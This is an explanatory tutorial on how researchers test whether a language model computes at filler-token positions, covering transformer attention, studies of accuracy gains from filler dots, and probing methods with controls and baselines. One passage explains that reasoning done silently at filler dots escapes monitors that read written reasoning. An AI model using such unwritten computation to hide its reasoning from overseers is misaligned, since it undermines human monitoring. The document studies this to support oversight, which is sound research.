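# How to establish that a language model computes at a particular token position

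## What it means for a computation to happen at a token position

A large language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. The text is split into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and the network computes a long series of vectors (lists of numbers) for each token to make its prediction. Interpretability researchers, who study these vectors, can often read facts from them. For example, when a model is asked about tungsten, a small classifier may output the atomic number 74 when given the vectors at a token well after the word "tungsten", perhaps at a dot with no meaning of its own.

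The model may have computed 74 at that dot. But the number could also have come from another position, or the classifier could have computed it, and in either case the model might not use it. Telling these possibilities apart requires some knowledge of how the network moves information between positions.

### Columns, layers and attention

Nearly all current language models are transformers. In a chapter of their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe a transformer as a row of columns, one for each token. A token position is one place in the sequence together with the column above it. A vector representing the token enters at the bottom of the column and passes up through a stack of layers, 12 in a small model and 96 or more in a large one. Each layer adds to the vector, and the running total is called the residual stream.

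Write h(ℓ, t) for the residual stream at position t after layer ℓ. Leaving out some rescaling steps, each layer does this:

h(ℓ, t) = h(ℓ−1, t) + attention(ℓ, t) + MLP(ℓ, t)

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on each position separately, using the same weights at every position. Its only input at position t is the residual stream at that position. Only attention brings in information from other positions. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a 2026 paper on how models represent uncertainty, formalises this in a proposition that the residual stream is the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), adds a rough division of labour in which attention mainly routes and combines information, and MLPs often transform it or retrieve facts.

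Attention works like a lookup. Each position turns its stream into a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. The model compares the query at position t with the key at every position s up to and including t, and converts the scores into weights that sum to one. Position t then receives the weighted sum of the values:

output(t) = Σ α(t, s) · v(s), over all s ≤ t

where α(t, s) comes from applying a softmax to the scores q(t)·k(s)/√d, and d is the length of the query and key vectors. Each layer runs several such lookups, called attention heads, side by side.

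The condition s ≤ t is the causal mask. A model that learns to predict the next word must not have access to that word, so the mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. Later text therefore cannot alter an earlier column, and the keys and values of past tokens never change. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that software can therefore store them in a KV cache and reuse them for each new token instead of recomputing them. These keys and values are all that a later position gets from an earlier one.

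### The forward pass as a grid

A forward pass, the model's run over a text, can be laid out as a grid of cells, with a column for each token position and a row for each layer. The cell at layer ℓ and position t, written (ℓ, t), takes input from the cell directly below it and, through attention, from the cells to its left in layer ℓ−1. Information can therefore move straight up or up and to the right, but not left, down, or sideways within a layer.

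The grid is large. DeepSeek V3, an openly available model, has 61 layers and keeps 7,168 numbers in each cell, so ten dots fill 610 cells with about 4.4 million numbers.

Every move to the right in the grid also goes up, so no path can have more steps than the model has layers. Tang and Lu, in *Turbo Connection*, treat this fixed limit as the standard transformer's main constraint on reasoning, and propose extra connections from high layers back to low ones to get around it. Adding positions gives the model more cells to work in but doesn't allow a longer chain of steps. A model ordinarily gets around the limit by writing out an intermediate result. If it writes "74" and reads it back, that number enters at the bottom of a new column, where every layer can process it. A dot that the experimenter typed in advance doesn't carry a computed result back to the bottom layer.

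Layer order also limits what one column can pass to another. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that an attention head may have to compute something that an earlier column also computes, because the earlier column computes it only at a higher layer. Suppose the column over "tungsten" produces 74 at layer 40. If the column over a later dot needs 74 at layer 30, it can't copy the number from the "tungsten" column and has to retrieve it separately. The same number can therefore form independently in several columns, so finding it in an earlier column doesn't prove that a later one copied it.

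Whatever the model first computes in the last layer at a dot's position affects only its prediction of the next token. If that token is another typed-in dot, the prediction is not used.

### Tungsten plus carbon

The running example comes from Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, who put questions like this one to DeepSeek V3 and to Kimi K2, another large open model:

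What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?

Tungsten is element 74 and carbon is element 6, so the answer is 80. After the question comes a row of dots, then the word "Answer:", and the model has to give the number straight away with no written working. The dots are filler tokens, a fixed sequence that is the same for every question. The numbers 74 and 6 are intermediate values: the model presumably needs them on the way to 80, but it never writes them out. (Accuracy on such questions rises somewhat when the dots are there, which is why anyone looks inside them.)

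The model could produce the answer as follows, with invented layer numbers. The words "atomic number of" precede "tungsten", so the column over "tungsten" can use them, and by layer 20 an MLP there has added 74 to the stream. The column over "carbon" produces 6 in the same way. At layer 25, attention heads in the column over one of the dots copy both numbers into that column. An MLP there adds them, and by layer 45 the dot's stream holds 80. At layer 50, attention heads at the answer position, the last position of the prompt, copy 80 from the dot, and the output layer turns it into text.

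The mask rules out some other routes. The sum cannot form at "tungsten", since nothing in that column depends on which element comes next. A dot placed before the question cannot hold any information about tungsten. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, predicted for this reason that filler at the start of a prompt would not help, and Brauer and colleagues saw no gain on their tasks when they put the filler first.

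The model could still reach the answer in many other ways. The answer position could read 74 and 6 directly from the question and add them, while the dot positions contribute nothing. Or the dot positions could read only the names of the elements and do the retrieval themselves. The output text would be the same in every case.

Measurements by Brauer and colleagues suggest that the dots are at least on the path from question to answer. At layer 40 of DeepSeek V3, the answer position gives 15.8% of its attention to the question when there is no filler. With filler, this falls to 3–4%, and a row of ten dots receives 13%. The dots direct 5–12% of their attention to the question in the middle layers. Brauer and colleagues describe this as a relay from question to filler to answer. They also used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to activations from earlier layers. With ten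 dots, the number for the first element in the question (tungsten, for example) showed up most strongly in the first few dots, and the other element's number further along. On questions that the model got right, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer position. However, attention weights don't identify what information moves between positions, and a logit lens readout at a dot doesn't establish how the information got there.

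The token position where a computation happens matters for oversight. When a model writes out its reasoning, a person or a monitoring program can read it, but a row of dots contains no reasoning to read. *Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, ties the safety of advanced AI to people's ability to audit systems, monitor them and investigate incidents afterwards. If a model answers after a row of dots, overseers have to read its activations, which requires knowing which ones to read and how to interpret what they find. If the model computes the answer at the dots, a monitor there can follow the steps. If the dots only hold copies of numbers computed elsewhere, the monitor may still detect those numbers but will miss how the model arrived at them. If the dots help only by shifting the model's general behaviour, there is no question-specific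 step there to find.

### Four claims about one dot

Take a single dot from the middle of the row. Someone might say any of the following about it:

1. The number 74 is decodable at the dot: some stated readout predicts it from the activations there.
2. The answer causally uses what the dot holds. Replace the dot's contents with those from a question about iron (element 26) plus carbon, and the answer moves from 80 to 32.
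3. The model needs the dot, in the sense that it answers such questions less well without it.
4. The model computes 74, or 80, at the dot. The number forms in that column out of other ingredients and does not arrive ready-made.

Evidence that information at a token position is decodable, used or needed does not establish that the model computed it there, and the reason is different in each case.

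A value can be decodable at a position without having been computed there. Suppose the model retrieves 74 in the column over "tungsten" by layer 20, and a head in the dot's column copies it across at layer 25. A probe (a small classifier or regressor that an experimenter trains on the activations) will then find 74 at the dot from that layer on, with excellent accuracy, although the dot's column only received it. If only the name "tungsten" reaches the dot, a probe that has seen enough examples can learn that tungsten goes with 74, and will output 74 even if the model never looked the number up. The two-element questions in *Reading Between the Dots* draw on just 100 elements, so the probe would only need to learn a table of 100 entries. The logit lens is much less prone to this second problem because it isn't trained on the periodic table, but it is just as prone to the copying problem.

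Causal use is better evidence because it ties the dot to the answer, but it doesn't show that the dot computed anything. 74 might form at "tungsten", after which a head copies it to the dot and the answer position reads it from there instead of from the question. Swapping in the iron dot would then change the answer to 32, just as it would if the retrieval had happened at the dot.

*All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) studies how Llama-3-8B handles sums of three numbers without writing out any steps. For nearly the first half of the layers, the researchers replaced the state at each position with an average over many problems that had the same token there, which removed whatever the position had picked up from the other numbers. They then let only the last position read from the others, for just two layers. The cut-down model still solved 99.5% of the problems that the intact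 model got right. In the cut-down model, the positions of the three numbers matter causally, because the last position has no other source for them, but none of them computes a partial sum. The experiment shows that the model can work this way, but it doesn't show that the intact model never forms partial sums earlier on. The pattern also doesn't hold for every task. Mamidanna and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work on two-step factual questions, where models settled one fact in the early layers and passed it on to the final positions.

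Need is the loosest of these senses. Adding a row of dots moves the answer position further from the question, gives the attention heads new positions to attend to, and may act as a cue that a bare number should follow. Any of these could raise accuracy on the tungsten question even if no dot holds anything about tungsten. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) gave models multiplication problems with no worked examples in the prompt, and found a gain from filler that remained even when the filler was prevented from reading any of the earlier text. Filler with no access to the question cannot compute anything about it. The paper suggests that the benefit in this case may come from shifts in attention or position.

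The implications also fail in the other direction. A dot's column could add 74 and 6 while the answer position did its own addition without using the result. A column could compute 80 but represent it in a format that the chosen readout can't detect. A model might also do the sum at the dots when they are present, but do it equally well at the answer position when they are absent. Brauer and colleagues found that on questions DeepSeek V3 got right without filler, the sum was the most strongly decoded value at the answer position, so the model can evidently do the addition without dots.

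A model computes a value "at the dot" if the value forms there from the position's inputs, and no attention head copied it in after it formed elsewhere. Checking this means examining what flows into the position as well as what the position contains. Attention heads multiply whatever they carry by their own weight matrices, so a value can change form as it moves between positions, and then it's not obvious which position computed it. A single dot may also be the wrong unit. When Baherwani and colleagues copied activations from a helpful kind of filler into a less helpful kind in the open model Qwen3-235B, copying them at one position was not enough. The useful signal seemed to be spread over the whole row of filler tokens.

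### Why decodability is cheap

Decodability is the easiest of the four claims to support and the easiest to overinterpret. One reason is the causal mask, which makes the state at a position depend only on the tokens up to and including that position, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) states in its problem set-up. With the weights fixed, everything in a dot's column is a function of the prefix, which contains the words "tungsten" and "carbon".

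That function loses very little information about the prompt. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, two different prompts have zero probability, over the random choice of starting weights, of leading to the same final state at the last token. Billions of comparisons on six real models also found no collisions. So if the prompt ends at our dot, the state at that one position in principle identifies the entire question.

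It follows that one function maps the dot's activation to 74, another to 80, another to 444 (the product of 74 and 6), and another to the number of letters in "tungsten", whether or not the model has ever computed any of these numbers. The theorem also covers networks with random weights, so the dots in an untrained network with no knowledge of chemistry "contain" the atomic number of tungsten in the same sense. A strong enough readout can recover the question from the activation and compute the answer itself.

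Even if a function maps the state at the dot to 74, a probe of ordinary size may not find it from a few thousand examples. The recovery algorithm that Nikolaou and colleagues built uses the states at all positions, and they leave efficient recovery from a single final state to future work.

Information theory has a compact statement of the same problem, the data-processing inequality. If X is the prompt, H an activation that the model computes from X, and V the value of interest, then

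I(V; H) ≤ I(V; X)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Processing cannot add information about V that the prompt lacked. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied this to BERT, an earlier language model, and concluded that its representations hold exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself. On this view there is no difference between a probe that finds the structure in the representation and a probe that learns the task, and they suggest that probing "may not be a well grounded enterprise at all".

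That seems too pessimistic. It leaves out ease of extraction, as Pimentel and colleagues themselves point out. *Conditional probing* (2021) argues along these lines that a representation can be more useful than the raw text because the network has already done some of the computation and left the information in a form that a simple readout can extract. Barez and colleagues similarly distinguish between a property that is merely computable from an activation and one that the activation encodes.

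So the simplicity of the readout matters a lot. If a linear probe finds 74 at the dot, and the same kind of probe fails on the raw word vectors when tested on elements it has not seen, it is reasonable to think the model did the retrieval. But the dot's column takes input from every column to its left, so the retrieval could have happened in any of them.

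## Testing whether extra positions improve the answer

The simplest test compares a model's accuracy on the same questions with and without a row of dots before the answer, allowing no written working in either case. If the model does better with the dots, it needs them in the loose sense introduced earlier. The test is easy to run and doesn't require access to activations, so it also works on models such as Claude and Gemini, whose activations outsiders can't read.

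### The paired comparison

Brauer and colleagues first tell DeepSeek V3 to answer immediately with just a number, and that ten filler tokens will follow the question. They then show it five worked examples, each with a question, filler dots and a bare answer, followed by the real question with its own dots. Baherwani and colleagues use ten examples. For the comparison without filler, they remove it from both the examples and the final question.

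The questions have to be hard enough that the model can improve, but not so hard that it almost always fails. GPT-5.5 solved 99.8% of the arithmetic problems in Baherwani and colleagues' set without filler, so filler could hardly help. Qwen3.5-397B solved 0.9% of them in one set-up, and filler made no difference there either.

Because both conditions use the same questions, the experimenter can compare them pair by pair. Brauer and colleagues gave DeepSeek V3 1,500 questions of the tungsten-plus-carbon kind. With counting filler (1 2 3 and so on), the model got 135 questions right that it had got wrong without filler. That is 9% of the set, but the net gain is much smaller, because other questions went from right to wrong. McNemar's test, the usual one for paired yes-or-no results, looks only at the questions whose result changed:

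χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

where b counts the changes from wrong to right and c the changes from right to wrong. Brauer and colleagues report b = 135 and a p-value of about 0.0005. They don't report c, but these figures imply that it is about 84, which makes the net gain about 51 questions, or 3.4 percentage points. Treating the two runs as independent samples would give a p-value of roughly 0.03, so the pairing makes the same data a good deal more convincing. It is also a warning against reading the 135 as questions that the filler "solved". Almost any change to a prompt flips some answers in both directions, and the 84 losses give an idea of how much flipping of that kind went on.

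### Parallel work without extra steps

In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues and, separately, Kshitij Sachan tested commercial models, including Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, and found the same accuracy with filler tokens as without. This left open whether transformers can't use filler tokens or these models hadn't learned to. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman settled this in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) by training a small transformer (4 layers, 34 million parameters) on a puzzle called 3SUM.

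In 3SUM, the model gets a list of short digit strings and has to decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit, ignoring tens. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, since 1+7+2 and 0+3+7 both equal 10. On lists of 12 strings with three digits each, the model reached 100% accuracy with dots. Models trained without dots got 66%, close to guessing, even after five times as many training steps. On lists of six strings, both kinds of model could learn the task.

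In the puzzle, a list of n strings has about n²/2 pairs, and the model can use each dot to add up one pair in one layer. In the next layer, it can search at each dot for a third string that cancels the sum, and it then checks at the answer position whether any dot found one. A longer list needs more dots but the same number of steps, because the model processes the dots in parallel.

Pfau and colleagues make the point more formally. A transformer reading n tokens can do no more than a circuit of fixed depth whose size is polynomial in n, which limits it to a class of problems called TC⁰. Adding a polynomial number of filler tokens makes the circuit larger, but its size is still polynomial in n and its depth doesn't change. The model therefore stays within TC⁰, although it can probably solve more of the problems in that class. With enough written reasoning, by contrast, a transformer can solve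 problems that theorists believe lie outside TC⁰, such as determining whether two points in a network are connected. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) likewise describes filler as extra parallel computation.

When a model is asked to add the atomic numbers of tungsten (74) and carbon (6), filler dots could give it more positions at which to look up the numbers or attempt the addition, but they don't give it more layers for adding the numbers after it has looked them up.

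Teaching the small model to use the dots was hard. When Pfau and colleagues trained it only on examples with dots, it stayed at about 71% on lists of 14 strings, no better than without them. It succeeded when half of the training examples spelled out the pair sums in steps that could be computed in parallel over a row of dots. When each written step depended on the result of an earlier one, the model failed to learn to use the dots in almost every training run. Steps in ordinary written reasoning mostly do depend on earlier ones, so Pfau and colleagues thought that the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler. They also expected integer addition to be too simple a task for large models to show a gain, but later evidence counts against this.

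### Results on current models

Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested 17 models on 907 fairly easy competition problems and on generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations. On the competition problems, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45.2% to 51.0% with a count from 1 to 300 as filler (paired test, p ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁷). Claude Opus 4 and two Gemini models gained about seven percentage points each. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and the smaller Claude Haiku models showed no reliable change.

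Brauer and colleagues found gains in open models, which matters because researchers can examine their internals. The largest gain was on systems of equations. A typical problem defines bec = 50 and cad = 2bec − 21 among several irrelevant variables, and asks for 2cad − 29. Starting from 50, the model has to compute 100, 79, 158 and finally 129. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on such problems from 31.1% to 61.0%. On two-element questions, dots raised its accuracy only from 21.1% to 24.1%.

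The biggest gain came on a chain of dependent steps, which is a little surprising because filler adds no depth. But the chain is short, and DeepSeek V3 sometimes completes it without filler, so it must fit within the model's 61 layers. More positions might make the model more reliable on a chain that already fits, for instance by giving it several attempts. This explanation is a guess, and accuracy figures can't confirm it.

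Baherwani and colleagues compared 13 models on the same 1,000 problems per task, using the numbers 1 to 100 as filler, and found mixed results. Opus 4.5 gained 10 points or more on both arithmetic and four-digit multiplication. Gemini 3 Flash gained 10.7 points on arithmetic but only 1.0 on multiplication, where it already scored 96%. The open model GLM-5 had no significant gain on either task.

| Study | Model | Task | Without filler | With filler |
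|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Claude Opus 4.5 | Competition problems | 45.2% | 51.0% |
| Greenblatt | Gemini 3 Pro | Arithmetic | 53.2% | 31.8% |
| Greenblatt | DeepSeek V3 | Arithmetic | 16.7% | 18.0% |
| Brauer and colleagues | DeepSeek V3 | One fact plus a given number | 54% | 72% |
| Brauer and colleagues | DeepSeek V3 | Two facts | 21.1% | 24.1% |
| Brauer and colleagues | Kimi K2 | Two facts | 27.3% | 35.6% |
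| Brauer and colleagues | DeepSeek V3 | Systems of equations | 31.1% | 61.0% |
| Baherwani and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Arithmetic | 45.8% | 57.0% |
| Baherwani and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Multiplication | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Baherwani and colleagues | DeepSeek V3.2 | Arithmetic | 34.5% | 32.7% |
| Baherwani and colleagues | DeepSeek V3.2 | Multiplication | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Baherwani and colleagues | Qwen3-235B | Multiplication | 69.6% | 69.2% |

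Filler improves answers only for some models on some tasks. For example, it gives DeepSeek V3 a large gain on one kind of arithmetic but no significant gain on another. The newest models in these studies are Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, so the results may not carry over to models released later in 2026.

### Placement, wording and type of filler

If the dots help because the model works on the question at their positions, they should help only when they come after the question. Baherwani and colleagues tested this on Opus 4.5 with the word "pause" repeated many times. Filler after the question raised accuracy on multiplication from 71.8% to 80.7%, while filler before it gave 73.4%. On arithmetic, accuracy was 45.8% without filler, 52.5% with filler after the question, and 44.2% with filler before it. This fits Brauer and colleagues' experiments, which found no gain when the filler came first. Lengthening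 the prompt or adding odd tokens to it is therefore not enough to produce the gain.

The instruction might also do the work. Greenblatt's prompt told the model that the filler was there to give it "extra space to process the problem", and a reader of the post suggested that the model might take this as a sign that a correct answer was expected. Greenblatt then tried some variations on Opus 4.5:

| Instruction | Filler present? | Accuracy |
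|---|---|---|
| Original explanation | Yes | 51.1% |
| No explanation | Yes | 50.4% |
| "Distractor tokens" in place of "filler tokens" | Yes | 51.1% |
| Original explanation | No | 45.8% |

The baseline was 45.2%, so telling the model to expect filler without supplying any had almost no effect. Baherwani and colleagues also saw no change on Opus 4.5 when they removed the hint about filler from the system prompt, so the wording of the instruction doesn't explain the gain, at least for this model.

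The content of the filler matters more for some models than for others. Opus 4.5 scored 50% or 51% on the competition problems whether the filler was counting, dots or 300 words of lorem ipsum. When Brauer and colleagues asked DeepSeek V3 to add a number to a single fact, dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well. Scrambled numbers or letters did about 10 points worse, which would still be above the 54% baseline. A scrambled sequence supplies as many positions as an ordered one, so the number of positions can't be all that matters. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the filler has to be a sequence that doesn't disrupt the model.

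Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 types of filler, including prime numbers, fruits, US states and random tokens. On Qwen3-235B, the types that did the most harm with no worked examples in the prompt did best with five or ten. On Qwen3.5-397B with ten examples, the Fibonacci numbers raised accuracy by 1.5 points from a baseline of 90.6%, while a list of animals reduced it to zero. The model could still multiply, but after the animals it produced long outputs instead of short answers.

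Testing a single filler type is a poor basis for saying that a model can't use filler. But an experimenter who tries 17 types at several lengths and reports the best one will find a gain somewhere by luck. Baherwani and colleagues therefore give more weight to effects that recur across settings than to any single comparison.

### Keeping written reasoning out

The comparison is invalid if the model writes out some of its reasoning in its output. Models tend to do this on harder problems, so dropping those outputs leaves a set of problems that is easier than average.

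Excluding outputs that contain reasoning can greatly inflate the measured gain. When Baherwani and colleagues asked Opus 4.5 to produce the counting filler itself, it wrote out reasoning in 61.1% of its outputs on arithmetic. Accuracy on the outputs without reasoning was 67.4%, which looks like a gain of more than 20 points over the baseline. The researchers then typed the start of the answer into the model's turn, so that the model could only continue with a number. Reasoning almost disappeared, and accuracy fell to between 57% and 58%, so about half of the apparent gain had come from excluding the outputs with reasoning.

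Some companies don't let users type the start of the answer, so the model has to generate any filler there itself and may write out reasoning instead. Baherwani and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 rose from 61.7% to 91.7% on arithmetic, but when it generated counting filler, it wrote out reasoning in about 90% of its outputs, so the 30-point gain isn't good evidence that the extra positions helped. The figures for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 may have the same problem.

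Selection was a milder problem for Brauer and colleagues, who tested Kimi K2.5, a model trained to reason in writing. They let it generate its own filler before solving systems of equations, and kept the 71% of attempts that followed the format. Accuracy was 28.7% without filler, 39.2% with 25 dots and 45.8% with 25 counting tokens. Only 1% of the attempts contained written reasoning, and most of the rejected attempts had skipped the dots. When the researchers supplied the filler and blocked written reasoning, accuracy on the same task rose from 31% to 46%. Selection is therefore unlikely to account for much of the gain.

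### Other explanations for a gain

Even a clean gain has several possible causes, and extra computation at the dots is only one of them.

The filler itself could act as a cue. The wording test removes only the explanation of the filler, so a model might still treat a prompt containing a long count as a different kind of situation. Greenblatt replies that very different fillers, and even repeating the whole problem, give Opus 4.5 about the same gain, although one would expect them to cue the model differently. This makes a cue less likely but doesn't rule it out.

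Filler could also change the form of the answer. Qwen3.5-397B scored 0% on multiplication without worked examples and 90.6% with ten, so a low score may have little to do with arithmetic. Filler can break a model's format, as the animals did, so it could presumably repair it too. It may also have damaged Gemini 3 Pro's format. Counting filler lowered that model's arithmetic score by 21 points, but repeating the problem ten times raised it from 53.2% to 68.3%. Reporting how often the output has the required form, alongside the accuracy, would show how much of a change in accuracy comes from a change in form.

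Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025) offer a different kind of explanation in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*. They put rows of slashes between the system prompt and the question, and let the models write out their reasoning as usual. Most gains were small. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 72.3% to 74.6%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 41.8% to 42.1%.

Their explanation starts from the attention weights, which have to sum to one. Suppose that a head gives the original tokens scores sᵢ, and that the experimenter adds m filler tokens with the same score f and the same value vector v. With Z = Σ exp(sᵢ), the head's output becomes

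new output = λ · old output + (1 − λ) · v, where λ = Z / (Z + m · exp(f))

The filler slightly shrinks the head's original output and adds a nearly constant vector to it. Shi and colleagues found that this leaves fewer values near zero inside the first layer's MLP, and argue that the shift strengthens the representation of digits and operators. They then produced a similar shift directly, with no added tokens. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 72.4% unmodified, 75.0% with slashes and 73.4% with the direct shift. Llama-3.1-8B scored 43.0%, 44.9% and 45.8% in the same three conditions.

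If that is right, meaningless tokens can improve answers without the model computing anything at their positions. The size of the effect is uncertain, because Shi and colleagues picked the best-performing lengths in some of their comparisons, and using question marks instead of slashes lowered accuracy for several models.

The same mechanism probably doesn't explain the gains in Opus 4.5 or DeepSeek V3. It works by changing the computation at the question's tokens, which can attend only to what comes before them. Filler should therefore help most when placed before the question, but in Baherwani's and Brauer's experiments that placement didn't help. In Shi and colleagues' own tests, putting slashes at the end of the input reduced accuracy to zero because the model kept repeating them.

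A related effect could still occur at the answer position, which does attend to the filler that follows the question. This may explain the gain, mentioned earlier, that remained when the filler could not attend to any earlier text.

### From a gain to a location

If adding a row of filler dots improves the answer, the gain measures the effect of the whole row, not of any particular dot. It also doesn't show whether the model adds 74 and 6 at the dots or only stores the two numbers there.

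Varying the length of the filler is of limited help in showing whether the model computes at the filler positions. Opus 4.5 solved 46.8% of Greenblatt's arithmetic problems with no filler, 56.5% when it counted to 30, 58.7% when it counted to 100, and 55.5% when it counted to 1,000. Parallel work at the filler positions would produce a steady rise, but diluted attention could produce a similar curve, because λ in the formula above falls steadily as m grows.

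The placement test comes closest to showing where the model computes, because filler tokens can attend to the question only if they come after it. But moving the filler after the question also puts more distance between the question and the answer, so the test changes two things at once. Separating their effects requires keeping the filler after the question while blocking its attention to the question.

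The comparison is also informative only about questions whose result changes. DeepSeek V3 got roughly 370 of the 1,500 two-element questions right with counting filler. By the estimate above, it also got about 230 of those right without filler. We can't tell from accuracy whether the model worked out those 230 at the filler positions.

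## Decoding a value from a position and checking the probe

To read what a filler position holds, an experimenter needs a model with open weights, a target value, and a probe that predicts that value from the activations at that position. High scores are easy to get, so most of the work is finding out whether a score is due to the model, the probe, or the choice of test questions.

### Setting up the readout

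Suppose the target is the atomic number of the first element, which is 74 in the tungsten question. The experimenter runs the model on a few thousand questions, saves the vector h at one dot after one layer, and labels each vector with the correct number z. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, describes the probe as a second model that learns to predict z from h while the original model stays frozen. The usual linear probe is

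p(z | h) = softmax(A h + b)

The matrix A has one row for each possible label. Multiplying it by h and adding b gives each label a score, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training changes only A and b. Repeating the training at every layer and position shows where the number can be decoded.

The logit lens has nearly the same form, but A is the model's own output matrix, applied after a rescaling step and with no further training. Brauer and colleagues score it by how often the top-ranked number token exactly matches the target.

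A trained probe can memorise the atomic numbers of 100 elements, so the test set should contain elements that never occur in training. But if tungsten is held out, a classifier has no training examples for the label 74, because no other element has that atomic number. A linear regression avoids this problem by predicting a point on a number line. Another solution is to use different kinds of fact that share values. The one-fact questions in *Reading Between the Dots* include 125 ages at which famous people died as well as 118 atomic numbers. A probe trained only on the people could not have memorised anything about tungsten. If it still read 74 at the dot in a question about tungsten, the dot would presumably hold the number itself in a format common to both kinds of fact.

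The sum is a harder target because a linear probe can do the addition itself. Suppose one direction u reads off the first number, so that u·h ≈ 74, and another direction v reads off the second, so that v·h ≈ 6. Then (u + v)·h ≈ 80, even if the model never adds the two. In ordinary least-squares regression, the prediction for the sum is exactly the sum of the two separate predictions. A softmax probe can do the same by giving each label k the score 2ks − k², where s = (u + v)·h. This score is highest for the k nearest to s. If 74 and 6 are both decodable at the same place, decoding 80 there with a trained linear probe is therefore weak evidence that the model added them. The logit lens is better here because its direction for "80" comes from the model and isn't fitted to the experimenter's labels.

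### Has the probe memorised the answers?

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They worked with ELMo, an early language model, and trained probes to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. They then made a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label, which it keeps wherever it occurs. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its label. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

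selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes predict parts of speech equally well, but the large one can memorise nearly any labelling, so its 97.3% accuracy is poor evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe memorises a lot.

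Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present, which helps a probe that memorises. Token positions could differ in the same way. A probe might score higher on a dot that carries a clear copy of the name "tungsten" than on a dot that carries the number 74 less clearly.

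Giving each element a random number, say 12 for tungsten and 55 for carbon, and retraining the probe doesn't work well as a control if the probe is a classifier. Every element has its own atomic number, so a state that encodes 74 identifies tungsten just as well as the name does, and the probe can learn "74 means 12" as easily as "tungsten means 12". Selectivity would be near zero whether the state encodes the atomic number or only the name. The control becomes informative when several names share a value, as with the ages at death, or when the probe is a regression that benefits from the numbers being in order.

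Pimentel and colleagues object to the control task itself. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best solution is pure memorisation and the task hardly resembles language. They prefer to compare the activation with a deliberately reduced version of it, c(H), and to measure the gain in information about the value:

gain = I(V; H) − I(V; c(H))

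For example, the function c might keep only the word's identity. The choice between the two methods may not matter much, since Belinkov cites later work that found them almost equivalent in theory and in practice.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure effort as well as accuracy. They ask how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an online way to compute this: the probe predicts each label before training on it, and pays for its surprise,

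L = Σ −log₂ p(zₜ | hₜ, θₜ₋₁)

where θₜ₋₁ stands for the probe's parameters after the first t − 1 examples. If 100 atomic numbers are equally likely, the first label costs log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. A probe that has to memorise the table pays roughly that much the first time each element comes up, about 660 bits in all. A probe that reads a number which the model has laid out in order can start predicting unseen elements after a few examples, and pays less. Two probes with the same final accuracy can therefore have very different code lengths. Voita and Titov report that their measure doesn't need the careful tuning of probe size that selectivity does.

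### Baselines and information the task doesn't need

A probe accuracy such as 87.8% means little by itself, as Belinkov points out. Experimenters can compare it with the score from always guessing the most common label, from a probe on plain word vectors, or from a probe on the same network before training. Probes on untrained networks often score surprisingly well. In an untrained transformer, attention is spread roughly evenly, so a dot receives something like an average of the vectors in the question, and a probe may be able to decode the element named in the question from this average. Training can account only for the amount by which the trained model's score exceeds the untrained model's.

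Training can leave information in the activations that the task doesn't need. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense, so tense never varied and was useless for the task. They then gave the trained networks new sentences and probed for tense. In one type of network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, where chance was 50%. The probe was right 82.9% of the time for a network trained on the same number of ordinary pairs.

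Much of this came from the word vectors that the networks started with. In a related comparison, starting from random word vectors cut the accuracy on tense from 82.5% to 61.4%, which is still above chance. Ravichander and colleagues also found that networks encoded properties that occurred in their training data only as random noise. These were bag-of-words and recurrent networks, not transformers, but they are enough to refute the general inference from "decodable" to "needed for the task". (The next section looks at why networks carry such information.)

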